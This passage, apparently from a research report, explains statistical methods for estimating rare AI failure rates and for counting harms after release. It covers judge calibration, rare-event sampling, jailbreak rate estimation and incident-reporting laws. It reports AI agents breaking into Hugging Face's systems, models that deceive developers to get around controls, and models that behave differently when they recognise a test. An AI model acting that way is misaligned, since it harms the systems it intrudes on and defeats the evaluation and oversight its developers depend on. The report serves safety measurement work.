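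That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change too. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 12% of successes in the new test instead of 10%, perhaps because the answers are longer. The Rogan-Gladen estimate is then about 8%. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest estimating the error rates separately for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones. But testers can do that only for differences they have thought of.

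The disagreement is therefore mostly about how testers collect their labels. If they can label a fresh random sample from the test they are reporting, PPI++ is the better method and doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are stable. If they have only an old or deliberately enriched calibration set, they should use Rogan-Gladen and label some new rollouts to check whether the judge still makes errors at the same rates.

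### One calibration for two models

Sharing a calibration set between two models saves labels, but it assumes the judge is equally good at judging both. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler took the judge's error rates from the labelled answers of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and used them to correct the counts for both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B. On the biology questions, with wrong answers counted as failures, the results were:

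| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Raw flag rate | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | 75.6% | 42.3% |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 19.3% | 34.2% |

Gemma really failed less often, by 4.8 points. The shared correction made it look worse by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge had wrongly flagged a quarter of Gemma's correct answers but only about 1% of Qwen's, and the correction treated most of Gemma's extra flags as real failures. Fiedler derives the size of this bias, which for failure rates is

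bias = [failure rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − failure rate) × difference in specificity] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Each difference is Gemma's value minus Qwen's, and the divisor uses Qwen's values. The result is 46 points, which is most of the 52-point error in Gemma's rate. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from 53 points in one direction to 64 in the other. PPI++ with separate labels estimated the gap in the right direction but made it about three times too large.

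When a failure is rare, the difference in the judge's specificity between models is almost all that matters. Suppose a judge like the one in the running example has a specificity of 0.9990 on one model and 0.9989 on another. Applying the same correction to both adds about 330 false failures per million to the second model's estimated rate. The true rate for both models might be 100 per million.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, along with the difference between the models' values and its interval. This would have revealed the problem in biology. But on the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, and the shared correction still made Gemma look 3 to 16 points worse when the models were practically tied. When the calibration sets are small, an interval that includes zero is weak evidence that one correction suits both models,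 so testers comparing two models should label some outputs from each.

### Faults that the judge could not see

A judge can have a respectable sensitivity even if it can't tell faulty runs from correct ones. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk where a scripted agent looks up orders, checks whether customers are eligible for refunds and writes a reply. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged.

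A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults of those four types. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical in the correct run, and it flagged the correct versions just as often. Across 100 correct runs it raised 33 false alarms, including 13 on the 17 ordinary full-price refunds. Its measured recall depended on which scenarios contained the faults.

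Mohammadi's remedy is to pair each faulty run with the correct run it came from and subtract the two flag rates. For the four hidden fault types, the difference was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But 100 correct runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Its 95% interval goes up to 3.6%, and at that rate a failure affecting 1 in 10,000 runs would account for about 1 flag in 400.

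The step-checking judge also missed most cases of another fault type, which added an invented promise to the reply. It caught one of the four wordings in all 8 attempts, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts didn't help, because all three were wrong on most of the misses.

The step-checking judge detected planted faults more often than real ones. Mohammadi let a model run the support desk for 60 episodes, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The sample of real failures is small, but even the upper end of the exact 95% interval for their detection rate, 75%, is below the 88% for planted faults.

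The error rates weren't stable over time either. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with a newer version of the software that runs the model, its recall on the hidden faults fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. A measured sensitivity therefore applies only to the judge, prompt and software version tested, and testers need to measure it again when any of them changes.

### Extrapolating from 50 answers

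One of Ren's tests of the medical assistant checked whether answers stayed within the guideline passages given to the model. A detector called Lynx examined 2,989 answers for each combination of model and prompt. GPT-5 then reread every answer Lynx flagged and kept only contradictions and claims the passages didn't support. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B with the most detailed prompt, 29 failures remained, a rate of 0.97%.

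To estimate how many failures this verified count missed, Ren had GPT-5 reread 50 of the answers Lynx had passed, then extrapolated the result to all the answers Lynx had passed, typically about 2,800. The estimated failure rate for the same model and prompt was 96.0%, which implies that GPT-5 rejected about 48 of the 50.

Sampling error can't explain the gap, because 48 out of 50 would be extremely unlikely if failures were rare. Ren attributes the gap to GPT-5 judging strictly against three short passages, so that it counted sound medical advice from outside them as unsupported. Qwen wrote the longest answers, which gave GPT-5 the most material to reject. This combination was the most faithful of the nine by the verified count but the least faithful by the extrapolated rate.

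Ren reports the 0.97% as the main result and publishes the 96% with a warning. The 96% is not credible as a rate of harmful or mistaken answers. But the 0.97% would be an estimate of the true rate only if Lynx had missed nothing, and the attempt to check that failed because the reference standard was unsuitable. Two clinicians could have read the 50 answers in an afternoon and settled whether GPT-5's objections identified failures that matter.

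The extrapolation would have been fragile even with a better reference standard. Each of the 50 answers represented nearly 60 others, so a single mistaken rejection would have added twice the number of verified failures to the estimate.

### A protocol for a failure near one in 10,000

Suppose testers want to estimate the rate of a failure they expect in about 1 in 10,000 rollouts. They have a judge with an adjustable threshold and a few hundred hours of reviewers' time.

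1. **Fix the definitions.** They write down what counts as a failure, which prompts the claim will cover, and which versions of the system, judge and software they are using. Two reviewers try the definition on the same examples, and the testers rewrite it if the reviewers disagree.
2. **Run the judge with a low threshold.** Say it then has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.998. A million rollouts contain about 100 failures, of which it flags 80, along with 2,000 successes.
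3. **Check every flag.** At two minutes each, the 2,080 flags take about 70 hours. A second reviewer rechecks the ones that look like failures. This leaves a verified count of 80.
4. **Measure sensitivity on known failures.** The testers collect 100, if possible from user complaints or manual testing and not from this judge's own earlier flags. They also run the judge on a corrected version of each one. If it flags many of those too, it is reacting to the scenario and not to the failure, and its sensitivity may be different in other scenarios.
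5. **Review a random sample of unflagged rollouts.** Three thousand take 100 hours.

If the judge flags 80 of the 100 known failures, dividing the verified count of 80 per million by 0.80 gives an estimate of 100 failures per million. The standard error is about 12% of the estimate, mostly from chance variation in the verified count. It would be 15% with 25 known failures and 11% with 400, so there is little reason to collect more than 100 unless the testers want separate figures for different types of failure.

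The random sample in step 5 is too small to measure sensitivity, but it can catch a badly wrong estimate. If the sensitivity estimate of 0.80 is right, there are only 20 misses in the million rollouts, and a sample of 3,000 has a 94% chance of containing none. If the judge catches only 10% of failures, the 80 verified ones imply 720 misses, and the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one. If the true sensitivity is 50%, that chance is 21%. Testers who find even one confirmed miss should suspect that their known failures were too easy to detect.

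If the sample contains no misses, the results support three claims of different strength:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| At least 80 of these million rollouts failed | The reviewers' judgement of the flags |
| The failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.3 in 10,000 | The known failures being as easy to flag as the real ones |
| The failure rate is below about 1 in 900 | The reviewers and the random sample, with no assumption about the judge's sensitivity |

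Lowering the last figure to 1 in 5,000 would require reviewing about 25,000 unflagged items and finding no misses. The review would take more than 800 hours. Even if the judge's sensitivity were 0.80, there would be a 40% chance of finding a miss and not reaching 1 in 5,000.

The middle claim also needs a wider interval if the million rollouts came from, say, 10,000 prompts with 100 rollouts each, because failures may cluster on a few prompts. Testers can account for this by recalculating the estimate on many random samples of prompts, keeping each prompt's rollouts together. They should name the set of prompts in the claim, since the estimate excludes failures that those prompts never trigger. They can't claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, because the interval extends above that rate.

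## Testing AI systems when the test rarely triggers the failure

Even a perfect judge flags nothing if the failure never happens during the test. In the protocol above, a million rollouts contained about 100 failures, and the difficulty was spotting them. If testers can run only 10,000 rollouts, or choose prompts that seldom provoke the failure, it may not occur at all.

This loss is one more link in the chain from a failure to a recorded case, so it multiplies with the judge's sensitivity:

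verified rate in the test = rate in real use × (rate in the test ÷ rate in real use) × judge's sensitivity

Suppose a system fails in 1 of 10,000 real uses, the test prompts provoke the failure a fifth as often, and the judge detects 30% of the failures that occur. Reviewers will verify about 6 failures per million rollouts, while users will encounter about 100 per million uses. The real rate is therefore 1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.3), or about 17, times the verified rate. Testers who correct only for the failures the judge misses will estimate 20 per million.

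The ratio in brackets can be above 1, unlike a sensitivity, because testers often choose prompts meant to provoke failures. To measure the ratio directly, testers would need the real-use rate, which they are trying to predict.

### A failure too rare for the test

A failure that occurs once in a million interactions has a 99% chance of not appearing in 10,000 rollouts. If people use the system a billion times, the failure will occur about 1,000 times. By the rule of three, 10,000 rollouts without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

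Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite an evaluation that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 rollouts. Even if the judge missed no failures, that result only shows that the rate on those prompts is below about 1 in 930.

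Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within about 10% requires observing roughly 100 failures, which takes about 100 million rollouts. Researchers have tried several ways to estimate such rates with far fewer rollouts.

### Running the same prompts many times

A model may refuse a dangerous request several times and then comply, so one answer per prompt can be misleading. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) took about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each of 18 risk categories, and generated 100 answers to each. An LLM judge labelled every answer. Averaging the prompts' failure rates gives a rate per answer, and multiplying that by the expected number of uses projects the number of incidents.

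The projection depends heavily on what counts as a failure. These are the projected incidents per 100,000 answers for two of the models:

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| The above and incoherent answers | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma's figure nearly quadruples when failures to refuse are included, and GPT-OSS's more than quadruples when gibberish is included. Gemma looks worse under all three definitions, by a factor of 2.5 to 11 depending on which is used.

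The projections also assume that every user sends prompts like these 90. If only 1 in 1,000 requests resembles them and the rest never trigger a harmful answer, Gemma would give about 5 harmful answers in 100,000 requests instead of 5,361.

The 9,000 answers are also not equivalent to 9,000 independent trials. The answers in the table were generated at a *temperature* of zero, where a model nearly always picks its most likely next word, so many of the 100 answers to a prompt may be nearly identical. Broadwater treats independence as an approximation and warns that it may understate the uncertainty. If a kind of failure affects 1 prompt in 100, there is a 40% chance that a set of 90 prompts will include none it affects, however often testers run them. With a fixed budget, testers who want an average rate should usually run more prompts fewer times each.

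Temperature also affects the failure rate. Raising it from zero to 0.8 lowered GPT-OSS's rate under the broadest definition from about 8% to 3%. Testers should therefore use the same settings as the released system.

### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Running a prompt many times also gives an estimate of its *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer to it contains the failure. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to predict what will happen with many more prompts than they tested. Their method has four steps:

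1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score at that point predicts the highest elicitation probability among n prompts.

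Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives some reason to expect a straight line, which means that every tenfold increase in prompts shrinks −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Three more tenfold increases, each shrinking it by another quarter, would give 10^−2.53, or about 1 in 340, for the most dangerous of a million prompts. If the measurement at 1,000 prompts had been 10^−5.5, the prediction would be about 1 in 60.

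The same line also predicts the share of prompts above any chosen elicitation probability, and the chance of at least one failure when people send n prompts once each:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each have an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

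For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual values. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

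Across all the sizes tested, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave an underestimate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores. An underestimate can lead a company to release an unsafe model.

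Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, which the researchers could calculate without generating answers. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

A line through the ten highest scores can't account for a kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these, and the line will then reflect only the most dangerous of the weaker prompts. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Nobody has checked its forecasts for a billion prompts, and the largest forecasts in Jones and colleagues' experiments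 were for about a thousand times as many prompts as the test set.

### Making failures common, then reweighting them

Testers can also change the test so that failures become common, then count each one for less. In *importance sampling*, the weight of each failure is its probability in real use divided by its probability in the changed test:

estimated rate = sum of the weights of all failures ÷ number of rollouts

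Suppose a system fails half the time when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and never otherwise. The phrase appears in 1 in a million real prompts, but the testers put it in 1 in 100. Their 10,000 rollouts will include about 100 with the phrase, and about 50 of those will fail. Because the phrase is 10,000 times as common in the test as in real prompts, each failure gets a weight of 1/10,000. The 50 failures therefore count as 0.005 failures in 10,000 rollouts, for an estimated rate of 1 in 2 million. In 10,000 ordinary rollouts, the testers would almost certainly have seen no failures.

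The testers in this example already knew the phrase. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) wrote algorithms that search for such inputs. They asked how often random text would make a small language model output a particular *token*, which is a word or piece of a word. They used more than 4 billion random runs to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

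One algorithm raised the chance of each input token according to how strongly it pushed the model towards the target output. Another changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find tokens that work only in combination. Both did better than random sampling, and the random walk did better than the other algorithm on larger models. However, these larger models had only four layers, and the inputs were artificial strings. The experiment shows that reweighting can estimate very low rates in this setting, but it does not show that the method works on conversations.

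If the search finds no failing input, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash, which is a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to work out by treating the codes as random.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply reweighting to whole answers. They start with a story from a small model, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They then keep or reject the new version using a rule that favours the rare property, such as being very hard to read. They repeat this with weaker and stronger versions of the rule, then combine all the stories with weights that correct for the rule's bias. Successive stories share their openings,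 so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent ones. They warn that such searches can become impractical for large or slow systems.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting* turns one very unlikely event into several moderately unlikely ones. It needs a score for how close each rollout came to failing:

1. Score 1,000 random rollouts and keep the top tenth.
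2. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and alter each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold.
3. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches actual failure.
4. Multiply the shares that got through each stage.

If the share at each of six stages is one tenth, the estimated rate is 1 in a million. Reaching that estimate takes 6,000 scored rollouts, plus the runs needed to alter the copies. Errors also multiply across stages, so if each share is 20% too high, the final estimate is about three times the true rate.

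Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on Wu and Hilton's task. They altered the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally just before choosing an output) rather than the text. Activations can change gradually, unlike words, so an estimate of zero is less likely. But the altered activations follow a distribution fitted to a sample of real ones, so the estimate will be biased if that distribution has the wrong shape far from the average.

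The best method in these tests also depended on how much more underestimates counted than overestimates. When both counted equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on two of three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

Wu and Hilton's penalty for errors was of this lopsided kind:

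penalty = r − ln(r) − 1, where r = true probability ÷ estimate

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high receives 1.4. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Testers facing a real failure don't know the true probabilities, so they can't fit this curve. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Testers should make that choice before they see the results.

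### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Companies often train a model further to suppress a failure, a step called *safety fine-tuning*, and then want to know how rare the failure has become. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of this training to make the failure common again. Their main example is a model, Qwen3-8B, that writes code to check a secret key. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the key. The method, ALE, has three steps:

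1. *Amplify.* For each possible next token, compare its probability before and after fine-tuning, and shift the earlier model's probabilities away from the fine-tuned ones:

   log probability = log(before) + α × [log(before) − log(after)] + a constant

   Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values go further in the unsafe direction.
2. *Locate.* Generate unlabelled answers at many values of α and measure how far their distribution has moved from the earlier model's. From this, pick a value at which failures should be common but their rate has not begun to level off.
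3. *Estimate.* Label 1,024 new rollouts at that value. The share that fail is the rate there. The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as α rises, and averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate. Then extrapolate:

   rate at target = rate at chosen α × e^[slope × (target − chosen α)]

In the example, the chosen α was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 rollouts (12%) failed. With a slope of 1.6, the fine-tuned model would fail about 1.8 times in 100,000. With a slope of 1.8, it would fail only a third as often, because the difference in slope compounds over the 5.5 units of α that the extrapolation covers.

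Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, at rates as low as a few in 100,000. Some of the direct counts took hundreds of thousands of rollouts. That is good accuracy for 1,024 labels. ALE also generates many answers that don't need to be judged, about 36,000 in total for the 14 short-code cases.

The same 1,024 rollouts can also give an importance-sampling estimate. These are five of the 12 estimates for longer pieces of code, where 1 would be a perfect match with the direct count:

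| Natural failures that also appeared in the amplified batch | Direct count, per million | ALE ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 100 | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 80 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 3,900 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 190 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting can count only the failures in the batch. In the top row, the amplified model wrote none of the faulty programs that the fine-tuned model naturally writes, so the estimate was nearly 80 times too low. Reweighting can also overestimate the rate, as in the next row, when a rare failure appears once and its enormous weight dominates the total. Extrapolation can work without the same programs appearing, but only if the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line. When the amplified failures matched the natural ones, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation.

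Testers can't tell which situation they are in without knowing what the natural failures look like, and learning that requires the direct count they were trying to avoid. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning that at least one is wrong, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they are accurate. In the 12% row, the estimates were within a factor of three of each other, yet one was 8 times too low and the other 24 times too low.

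All this evidence comes from one model writing short code for fixed prompts. ALE also requires the token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, which outside testers of a commercial model rarely have. It gives the failure rate only for the chosen prompts, so testers still need to know how often users send similar ones.

### Dividing by a classifier's recall

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, try to estimate the failure rate across all users, a few of whom attempt *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. They use multilevel splitting to estimate how many answers a classifier would flag, with a score calculated from the activations of a judge model. They then convert the result:

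true rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

*Precision*, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged answers that are real failures. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives the verified rate, and dividing that by recall accounts for the failures the classifier missed. If the classifier flags 2% of answers with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.4, the true rate is 3%.

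The conversion works only if precision and recall are the same in the new data as in the labelled sample used to measure them. Wang and colleagues tested this by switching to a different style of attack. With the old precision and recall, the estimate was wrong by about 42%. When they measured both again on the new attacks, the error fell to 2.93%. If recall alone had changed, a 42% underestimate would mean that it had dropped by 42%, for example from 0.40 to 0.23. Assuming constant recall is therefore unsafe even between two known kinds of attack, and testers can't measure recall on future kinds of attack because they have no labelled examples of them.

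Precision transfers even less well from one setting to another, because it depends on how common the failure is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge in the running example has a precision of 3% when 1 rollout in 10,000 fails and 23% when 1 in 1,000 does.

On the original style of attack, SCARCE's estimates were on average within 2.6% of the reference rates. But those rates were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the close match doesn't show that the estimates were that accurate. The same judge model that supplied the activations also produced the reference labels, so any jailbreak it can't recognise is missing from both the estimate and the reference.

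The estimated failure rate is low only because the researchers assumed that few users are attackers. Attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, which is common enough to count directly. Multiplying by an assumed 1 attacker per 1,000 users gives 5 to 25 failures per 100,000 interactions. If the real share is 1 in 10,000, the rate is ten times lower. The researchers also treated failures among ordinary users as negligible, but if 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests led to a failure, that would add 10 failures per 100,000 interactions.

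Wang and colleagues' inequality gives a lower bound on the true rate, because it limits how far their estimate can exceed that rate, though they call the estimate a statistically valid upper bound. At 95% confidence, the true rate is at least a twentieth of the estimate, and it could be any amount higher.

### Why test prompts may not represent real use

Suppose half of the test prompts are attacks that succeed 1 time in 1,000, and the other half are ordinary requests that fail 1 time in a million. The failure rate in the test is about 500 per million. If only 1 in 1,000 real requests is an attack, the rate in real use is about 2 per million, 250 times lower. Testers who know what share of real requests each kind makes up can correct for this by weighting the two failure rates by those shares.

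Weighting can't correct for a kind of use that the test leaves out. Suppose 2% of real use consists of long conversations in which the model fails 1 time in 1,000, and the test contains only single questions. These conversations add 20 failures per million, ten times as many as everything else combined. Running the same test prompts a million more times wouldn't reveal any of them.

Drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release makes such gaps less likely, and Jones and colleagues recommend both. But past requests are a poor guide to what people will ask of a more capable model, and attackers change their prompts when a model refuses. Models also sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them, so a low failure rate in a test may not hold in real use.

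## Counting AI harms after release

Counting harms after an AI system's release avoids the question of whether a test resembles real use. But testers have a record of every test run, whereas a failure after release may happen in a conversation that nobody else reads. It is counted only if a journalist, regulator, classifier or investigator finds it.

### Databases built from news reports

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the press. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how incidents reach these databases as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and disclose it, and then the report has to be found and judged to fit the database's definition of an incident. As in disease surveillance, the share of harms that gets recorded is the product of the shares that pass each step.

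The share of harms that reaches an incident database differs enormously between kinds of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's shocking answer has a 90% chance of being recognised as an AI failure, then a 50% chance of press coverage, then a 50% chance of being added to the database. The database would record about 1 in 4 such answers. Now suppose a faulty screening program rejects job applicants. If 10% of them suspect that something went wrong, 20% of those trace it to the program, the press covers 5% of those cases, and 20% of the covered cases are added to the database, it would record 1 in 5,000. Any single multiplier applied to the whole database would be badly wrong for at least one of these two harms.

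Incident databases probably miss a large share of AI harms. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media to the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, and that almost all of those reports are in English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases, warns that these databases favour sudden and alarming events. For example, a child may slowly become dependent on a chatbot without there ever being a single event that anyone could report.

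Duplicate entries, by contrast, inflate the count. According to the same study, one product can generate many incidents, and databases may record related events separately. The number of entries is therefore a reliable minimum only after someone has merged the duplicates and checked that an AI system caused each harm.

Comparisons between companies are difficult too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. But incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to the study. OpenAI's total could reflect more failures, more users or more press coverage.

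Trends in reported incidents are no easier to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably the stronger effect. A steady count could therefore hide a rise in incidents, just as steady figures could have hidden a rise in crime in Quetelet's data.

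No one appears to have published an estimate of any such database's sensitivity. Comparing two databases by capture-recapture would not supply one, because they draw on much the same news. At best, the overlap would indicate how many incidents the press had covered. A better method would be to take cases recorded elsewhere, such as complaints to a consumer regulator, and see what share of them the databases contain. Even that share would probably overstate the databases' sensitivity to harms that nobody complains about.

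### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reporting can capture incidents that never make the news, because the companies required to report have the logs. By late 2026, reporting requirements were in force in the European Union and California, and New York and Illinois had passed similar laws.

| | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
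| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | In force |
| New York | State authorities | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |

The European duty applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The state laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's reporting period starts when the developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), which described the law before its final amendment in March. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident.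 If death or serious injury is imminent, a developer in California must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An incident report in California needs little more than a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) exempts these reports from public records requests. The state must publish an anonymised summary every year, and the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many reports companies have filed.

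The number may be very low because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three states use the same four categories. Three of these require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

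In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met every part of the fourth category. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

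A reporting duty like this could have 100% sensitivity for the incidents it defines and still miss nearly every intrusion. If California's first summary contains no incidents, it could be because none occurred, companies did not discover them, they did not meet the definition, or companies failed to report them. The upper bounds for a search that finds nothing don't apply here, because nobody knows the sensitivity or even the number of trials.

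The European definition seems to be wider, but its boundary is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under EU law but thinks future incidents may not be. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that on 7 September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used a German website for weeks. The Commission would not say when the report arrived. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

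According to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*, officials told reporters in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed Brussels of intrusions before making them public. Informal contact of this kind helps the regulator, but a tally of formal filings would leave out anything that companies settled in a conversation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since asked California to widen the reporting duty. In proposals sent to the governor in October, both supported requiring reports on models that bypass safeguards or exceed the authority given to them, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). OpenAI had earlier asked the state to require monitoring of models still in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify*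 (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Californian law into practice, also says the state needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. If California widens the definition of a reportable incident, the number of reports should rise even if the models behave as before.

### Estimates from conversation logs

Companies that run chatbots can search conversations for signs of harm instead of waiting for complaints. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 and 150,000 people.

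The figures count people who seem to be in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. They miss anyone who is unwell but writes nothing that suggests it. The post also put 0.15% of users in a third category, emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one category, so adding the three percentages would count them more than once.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers. In a footnote, it explained that it has to accept some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. OpenAI did not report its precision or recall in the post, or state whether the percentages are raw flag rates or corrected estimates.

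If they are raw rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula shows what they could mean. The table gives the true number of affected users per 100,000, for two assumed values of the sensitivity:

| False flags per 100,000 unaffected users | Psychosis or mania (70 flagged), sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.4 | Suicidal planning (150 flagged), sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 175 | 188 | 375 |
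| 20 | 63 | 125 | 163 | 325 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 125 | 250 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

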